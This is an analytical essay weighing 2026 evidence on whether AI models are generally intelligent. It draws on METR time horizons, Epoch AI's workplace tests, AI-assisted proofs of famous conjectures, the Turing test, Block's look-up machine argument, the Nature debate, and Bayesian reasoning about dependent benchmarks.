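Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. This horizon is in human time, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

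The rapid growth in horizons is better established than any particular horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the test, included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In March Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave one model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could really mean anything from 12 to 62.

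The same multiple of human time can add very different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, and that difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

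### Why a 27-hour horizon is not a job

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing METR's results as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. A 50% success rate is far from enough to replace them. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A project of five tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time unless someone catches the mistakes along the way.

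METR's tasks also differ from most work in that a computer can check the answers. The November report included some tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations clearly useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

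Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This was twice the rate in March, but it implies a horizon of a few hours, not 27. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's. These ratios are rough because they compare company data with extrapolations, not with horizons METR measured. Some of the tasks staff assign may also be impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are.

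The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human graders compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes. At first the best agent matched the professional on only 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is no longer the company's best model, did so on 15.8%. The newer agents also had better harnesses, so the models account for only part of the improvement.

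### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could safely hand the task to the AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They still count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. A model can also earn many of its points on the easier criteria.

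GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while a human designer made a simple one.

The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also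 preferred their own work to better work by people.

This is good evidence that current models can't replace Epoch's researchers, but much weaker evidence that they lack general intelligence, because most adults would also fall short of Epoch's standard, probably by a wider margin. The recurring faults matter more than the scores, since someone who never questions a first attempt will have trouble with many kinds of unfamiliar work.

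### Solving famous problems

AI's results in mathematics give a very different impression. In 1946 Paul Erdős considered how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points with unit spacing has n − 1 such pairs, and a large square grid has almost 2n. Erdős conjectured that even in the best arrangement the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

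By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial transformation can undo another, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November, also with AI. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

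Nobody had the answers to these problems, so the models could not have retrieved them from their training data. This refutes the view that language models can only repeat stored answers. The training data certainly described methods that others had developed, but every human mathematician has also read about other people's methods.

The results are much weaker evidence of breadth, since a system could be very good at proofs and bad at everything else. They also don't show that the models are reliable, because a result needs only one correct proof, however many attempts failed.

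The results also don't show that models can choose good problems. Erdős and Riemann had chosen two of the problems, and generations of mathematicians had confirmed that they were worth solving. When people and a model produce a proof together, it is evidence of what they can do together, and we need more information to tell what the model could have done alone.

### How one system can do both

AI can settle a famous conjecture but can't design a clear chart, partly because of how developers train it. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the result. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it can't easily tell whether a research question is interesting. Checking also helps when people use the models, because they can keep the one good proof out of hundreds of attempts. But Epoch could write an article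 faster than it could read hundreds of drafts to find a good one.

A mathematical problem also usually states every requirement a solution must meet, whereas someone designing a chart has to work out what readers will find confusing, and no one can write all of that down in advance.

Models' strengths also vary among tasks with checkable answers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on Epoch's software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. These differences are small compared with the contrast between proofs and charts. Nearly all the tests in the studies that found strong correlations between models' benchmark scores had answer keys, so those correlations are a poor guide to performance in real work and research.

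*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it is often as good as an expert but still falls well short of people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick's definition requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He notes that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

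If a definition requires both breadth and depth, an extraordinary result in one field can't make up for poor work in others. Proving the Riemann hypothesis takes far more depth in mathematics than any definition requires, but it adds no breadth. How much the failures matter depends on how much depth the definition requires in every field. Epoch's results are direct evidence against the claim that a model has expert ability at most computer work, but little evidence against the claim that it matches an ordinary adult.

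### When ability is not what holds AI back

If few businesses use AI for a task, the AI may be bad at it, but it may also be too expensive or too slow. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of using a computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

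The cost of checking a model's work can determine whether the model is worth using. Suppose a task takes an employee four hours at $50 an hour. A model attempts it for $20 and succeeds half the time, and the employee redoes the failures. If checking the result takes an hour, the average cost is $170 ($20 for the model, $50 for checking and $100 for redoing failures), which is less than the $200 the employee would cost alone. If checking takes two and a half hours, the average cost is $245, and the company is better off without the model, even though the model is just as capable as in the first case.

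A model's usefulness also depends on what it can access and how work is organised. It can't answer a customer's complaint if the company won't let it see the order. Firms may also have to rearrange their work to benefit from AI. As the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues in an essay for the OECD, a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of taking over what people did. Comparing a machine's abilities with people's may therefore be a poor way to predict how useful it will be.

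Researchers can find which of these limits applies by removing them one at a time. If a model answers complaints well once it can see the orders, the problem was access. If it still answers badly with the orders, plenty of time and an unlimited budget, the problem is probably ability. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart looks like a failure of ability, since the model already had the examples it needed. But ability can improve quickly. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

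## Whether the combined evidence shows that current AI is generally intelligent

AI has settled famous conjectures, but the best public models fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees on every task taken from their work. Anyone who wants a single verdict on general intelligence has to combine such results. The oldest proposal for testing a machine avoids this by using only one test, a conversation.

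### Turing's test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to decide which is the person. Turing predicted that by about 2000 the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of deciding correctly after five minutes. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, points out that the word "intelligence" appears only once in Turing's paper after the title.

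Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 rounds of this game with two groups of people, undergraduates and paid online participants. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and one of four systems at the same time. One of the systems was ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that looks for keywords and replies with stock phrases. The researchers tested the two strongest models both with and without a persona, which is an instruction to play a particular human character. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives the results:

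| System | Share of games in which interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

If interrogators could not tell a system from a person, they would choose it as the human 50% of the time. Llama's 56% was statistically indistinguishable from that, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real people. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 met Turing's prediction, since interrogators identified it correctly only 64% of the time.

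The result is fairly weak evidence of general intelligence. Adding the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, which can't reflect a doubling of the model's intelligence. If the score measured closeness to people, 73% would mean that GPT-4.5 is more human than a human, which no one believes. The persona helped the model hide its strengths. Benjamin Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He also notes that the models needed people to tell them how to seem human.

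A machine could be generally intelligent and fail this test because it types too fast or knows too much. Conversely, ELIZA, a program that understands nothing, beat a real person in 23% of short chats.

### A machine that looks up its answers

A longer, tougher conversation would expose ELIZA. But in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even a perfect performance in such a conversation would not guarantee intelligence. He rejected the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types.

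Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and has sensible replies from one side. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Every answer is sensible, but Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of all its answers in advance.

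Block compares this to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once. The man copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so he seems brilliant even though the grandmasters are playing each other. A good performance is not evidence that the performer is intelligent if it only repeats what someone else's intelligence produced.

A machine that passed the Turing test by memorizing replies could not exist. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations. A smaller version of the machine would store one reply to each thing the interrogator might type at each point, but it would still need 10^75 replies after five remarks and 10^90 after six. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so the machine could not answer the sixth remark even if each reply took up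 only one atom. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends the Turing test on these grounds, and follows a paper by the same author called "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines".

Block answers that he needs only a logically possible machine, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He is right that if one conceivable system could have all the right behaviour and no intelligence, then intelligence is not just behaviour. But the machine's size matters a great deal to whether behaviour is good evidence of intelligence. The likelihood ratio depends on how often unintelligent systems would pass a behavioural test, and a system too large for anyone to build will never pass one.

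The more realistic worry is that AI relies on a mixture of memory and tricks. Block suggests that a machine with a modest store of conversations and some of ELIZA's techniques might do as well as most people, since people get bored and misread things. A language model trained on the test questions is partly like this. But such a mixture can't explain everything, because AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture when nobody had written a proof for it to look up.

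Block thinks a machine could be intelligent without working as people do. He would call Martians intelligent if they traded with us and wrote good articles for our journals, even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He claims only that some ways of producing the right behaviour are not intelligent.

### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing test) and David Danks published the best-known argument that AGI is already here, in *Nature*, in February 2026. Chen and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

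1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. We infer that other people have it from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. Current language models behave in the same ways, and often do better.
4. General intelligence is the best explanation of this behaviour.

They conclude that current models have general intelligence. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases without one. For example, a person clearly has general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it.

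They think no single test is decisive, so they describe three levels of increasingly demanding evidence, which Johnson summarises. The first is Turing-test level, which includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert level, which includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is superhuman level, which requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February they judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and pointed out that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. AI has since disproved two famous conjectures, so it has some claim to the third level too, at least in mathematics.

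Chen and colleagues also accuse sceptics of replacing each test a machine passes with a harder one. This is sometimes reasonable. People who thought that only a generally intelligent machine could beat a chess champion learned from Deep Blue that they were wrong about chess. It is unreasonable if the sceptics never say in advance what would change their minds. Some do make predictions. In September, Marcus expected GPT-6 Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and Epoch's results in October and November supported him.

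### Whether there is one thing to infer

Chen and colleagues mention the view that not even humans have general intelligence, but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. *Turing cycles* argues that this is where they go wrong. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and says that AI may therefore have it in one sense but not in another. It also objects to the switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of C-3PO.

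This objection weakens the inference from behaviour, though it does not refute the premise that humans have general intelligence, if that just means a broad range of abilities. If one underlying thing produced all our abilities, evidence of any of them would be evidence of the rest. But if general intelligence is a collection of abilities, an olympiad medal is evidence only of mathematical ability and perhaps reasoning, and we have to check memory and practical judgment separately.

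The philosopher Edward Feser, quoted in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, objects that Chen and colleagues have no serious definition of intelligence and end up relying on the Turing test, which he says can't distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation. But they rely on more than that test, since their second level includes solving hard problems. The distinction also makes little difference for many of these abilities. Someone who pretends to be a mathematician and writes a correct new proof has still proved the theorem. Feser's objection is stronger if "intelligence" means conscious thought or understanding, because a system might then have the abilities without being intelligent.

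### Whether models behave as people do

The premise that models show the same behaviour as people is an empirical claim, and the most detailed criticism of it comes from Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus. They published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online, also available as the preprint *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. They argue that benchmarks test narrow skills in tidy conditions and are easy to game. One of their examples is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy in 2014, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor English and gaps in knowledge.

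They also made several claims about what AI could not do, and the results of 2026 have overtaken some of these:

| Claim in the reply | Later evidence | How the claim stands |
|---|---|---|
| Models struggle with long tasks | METR found time horizons of up to 27 hours, but OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of staff tasks lasting two to four hours | Overtaken for tasks with checkable answers |
| The open problems that AI has solved may be obscure instead of deep | AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, and the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | Overtaken |
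| Models do not generalise reliably to new situations | Astra scored 99.9% on unfamiliar games when it could keep its reasoning, but models still failed Epoch's tasks | Overtaken for games with fixed rules, but not for open-ended work |
| Models need people to set, evaluate and correct their work | Models preferred their own work to better work by people in Epoch's test | Still largely true |
| AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years | The ten years have barely started | Too early to judge |

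The last claim is a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Even if it is right, it will be weak evidence about intelligence, because productivity also depends on cost and how firms organise work. The reply also mentions that models lack persistent goals, which general intelligence probably does not require.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite research in which medical models stayed accurate when key information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. A model that answers a question about a scan correctly without being given the scan is probably using a shortcut in the question, so its accuracy isn't a strength. The research dates from 2025, and newer models may do better, but results on mathematical proofs or puzzle games wouldn't show whether they do.

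Chen and colleagues respond to the complaint that models make things up by saying that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi objects at Daily Nous that this comparison depends on the word "hallucination", because a model that picks the wrong statistical association can make mistakes no person would make. Another commenter argues that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own knowledge is shaky, whereas a language model's errors are completely unpredictable.

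Both objections concern reliability more than breadth. A lawyer who knows she is weak on tax can send tax questions to a colleague, while one who is equally confident about everything is dangerous even if she makes the same number of errors. Researchers can test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy by asking it to rate its confidence in each answer and checking how often it is right at each level. A poor match would be a real difference from most competent adults. But strange mistakes don't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people can't see.

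### Whether general intelligence is the best explanation

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that even if a model behaves like an intelligent person across many tasks, its behaviour may come from very different processes. They give the example of pigeons that learned in a 1964 experiment to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could also sort photographs they had never seen, but this doesn't mean they could reason flexibly about people. The researchers make the same point with a study of how models and experts judge news sources.

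The pigeons are a reason for caution, but their behaviour was still informative. Their success with new photographs was good evidence that they could recognise people in pictures and had not just memorised the training set, though it didn't justify a much broader conclusion. A language model's record covers law, medicine, programming and conversation as well as mathematics, so it supports a much broader conclusion, but not one that extends to untested kinds of tasks.

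Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus offer a rival explanation, that models produce increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations of intelligent behaviour. This explanation is too vague to predict much. If it means that models should fail on problems unlike their training data, Astra's results on unfamiliar games count against it. If it only means that training adjusts a network to fit statistical patterns, it is true but does not specify what the network has learned.

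ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. For example, it noted a game's level, the direction a hub was facing and the length of each mechanism. Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" and the system a genuine advance. His concession gives up part of the rival explanation for at least one system. Most people would say that a player who writes down the rules of a new game, tests them and uses them to plan is reasoning.

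### The comparison with other people

Chen and colleagues say that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, so it is unfair to demand more of a machine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, replies that we also know other people are human. Each of us knows from our own case that a human brain can produce a good answer by thinking. Other people have similar brains, grew up among other people and went to school, so they probably produce theirs in a similar way. We know that a language model has no such brain, upbringing or schooling.

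Maudlin compares this with buying fruit. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to identify an apple. But it wouldn't be enough if many people had spent years making things that look like apples and some of them might be on the shelf. Wanting more than a glance wouldn't be a bias against artificial fruit. He would accept intelligence in a silicon-based alien more readily than in an AI, since the alien would presumably have evolved and not been built by engineers.

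Nearly all adults have general intelligence, so we might be 99.9% sure that a stranger has it before she speaks, and a few minutes of sensible conversation hardly change this figure. We therefore need little evidence to credit people with general intelligence, and the premise that we infer it from their behaviour is only partly true. For a machine, we might start at 10% or lower.

Biology and upbringing also affect how much we can infer from each test. If a woman wins a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, we can be confident that she remembers what she did yesterday and could learn to run a shop, although the olympiad tests neither. We know this from seeing which abilities occur together in people. Abilities occur together differently in machines, and models that can write excellent proofs still have trouble with Epoch's research articles. A model that reaches the second of Chen and colleagues'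 levels may therefore lack some abilities that an ordinary person at the first level has.

Maudlin goes further. When another commenter asked whether any performance could convince him by itself, he answered "No, of course not", because a look-up table could produce the same output. This doesn't follow. Someone who suspects that an apple is plastic can cut it open, taste it and plant the seeds, and if it keeps passing such tests, the suspicion eventually becomes silly. Knowing that engineers built a system is a reason to start with a low probability, not a probability of zero. Someone who starts at 1% and sees a system pass three independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, should end up at 88%.

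Maudlin adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs can be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

### When two tests count as one

The figure of 88% depends on the tests being independent. Suppose someone gives a system a 10% chance of having general intelligence, or odds of 1 to 9. If the system passes a test with a likelihood ratio of 9, the odds become 9 to 9, or a 50% chance. If it then passes a second, independent test with the same ratio, the odds become 81 to 9, or a 90% chance.

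Independence here means that, once we know whether the system has general intelligence, passing the first test doesn't change the chance of passing the second. Suppose instead that the second test has the same questions in a different order. Any system that passed the first will pass the second, whether it is intelligent or has memorised the answers, so the second pass has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

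Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 90% of the intelligent systems that passed the first test also pass the second. Normally only 10% of unintelligent systems would pass the second test, but 60% of those that passed the first do, because the shortcut they used often works on the second test too. The ratio for the second pass is then 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the probability that the system is intelligent from 50% to only 60%.

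This is why a long list of high scores can be much weaker evidence than it looks. Starting from a probability of 10%, twenty independent tests, each with a ratio of 9, would give odds of about a billion billion to one. If the first test had a ratio of 9 but each later test had a ratio of 1.05, all twenty would raise the probability to just 72%.

Results on different AI benchmarks probably depend heavily on one another. Developers train models on many tasks with checkable answers, which most benchmarks also have, and the same public text may contain hints for several benchmarks. Companies also choose which results to advertise. To measure this dependence, we would need to know how often a system without general intelligence passes one test after passing another. The strong correlations between benchmark scores do not measure this directly, because real general ability would produce correlations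 too.

Researchers can make a second test more independent by changing whatever might have allowed an unintelligent system to pass the first. If the first was a public exam, the second could use private questions. If both had an answer key, the next could be a month of work for a client whose requirements keep changing. The proofs of open conjectures and the results on ARC-AGI-3 are useful together because they exclude different kinds of memorisation. But proofs and games both have clear rules for success, so models might do well on both because they are much better at such tasks than at others.

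### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared the model's published results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over the decades. It concluded, "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, made a similar point in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

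The Society found plenty of results on recent benchmarks. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which test AI agents. Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Few people could score near that, so the result isn't evidence that Astra falls short of an ordinary adult.

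The older proposals are more varied:

| Test | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|
| Lovelace Test | Create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it |
| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Pass any test that examiners can build from the objects in a room, without knowing the test in advance |
| Wozniak Coffee Test | Go into an unfamiliar home and make coffee |
| Robot Student Test | Enrol at a university, take the classes and earn a degree |
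| Nilsson's employment test | Do most of the jobs that people do for pay |

The Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, and it noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. Astra could very likely pass for a person at least as well as GPT-4.5 did, but GPT-4.5's result does not establish this.

The Lovelace Test is a poor test for language models. Leon Bergen says people have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. A model might therefore pass only because its designers don't understand it well, and the same model could fail later if researchers learned to explain it.

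A missing test result is not evidence against a system unless its developer ran the test privately and hid a bad result. But the missing tests would be more informative than further benchmarks, because they are less dependent on the tests that models have already passed. A Robot Student would have to remember for several years what it learned, cope with vague assignments and notice when it was falling behind. Training on exam questions would not help much with most of this. A version without a robot body would be just as informative for anyone who thinks that general intelligence doesn't require a body.

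### What to conclude from all of it

The evidence supports different conclusions about different claims. Suppose the passes so far count as two independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, which together raise a starting probability of 10% to 90%. Epoch then reports that the system failed to meet its standard for employees. If the claim is that the system is as generally intelligent as an ordinary adult, the probability stays at about 90%, because perhaps 95% of systems with that ability would fail, as would 99% of those without it.

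If the claim is that the system can do most expert work on a computer, the passes were probably weaker evidence. But even if the claim started with a 90% probability, the failure would lower it to 50%, assuming that 10% of systems with this ability and 90% of those without it would fail. Epoch's models failed on many different tasks, so the true figure should be even lower, and the claim is probably false of current models.

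Chen and colleagues are therefore right that current models very probably have about the same breadth of ability as an ordinary adult on tasks that are set by someone else, can be done through a computer, and don't require months of learning. This claim is important but fairly modest. Shortcuts and memorised answers are a poor explanation for success on so many kinds of problems, some of which nobody had solved before. If general intelligence means only this breadth of ability, current AI has it.

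They are wrong to call the conclusion "straightforward", because many people mean more than this by general intelligence. An ordinary adult can start an unfamiliar job knowing very little, work out what it really requires, and be good at it six months later. Tests so far provide little evidence about whether any current model can do the same, even with a harness that saves its notes, because hardly anyone has let one try for that long.
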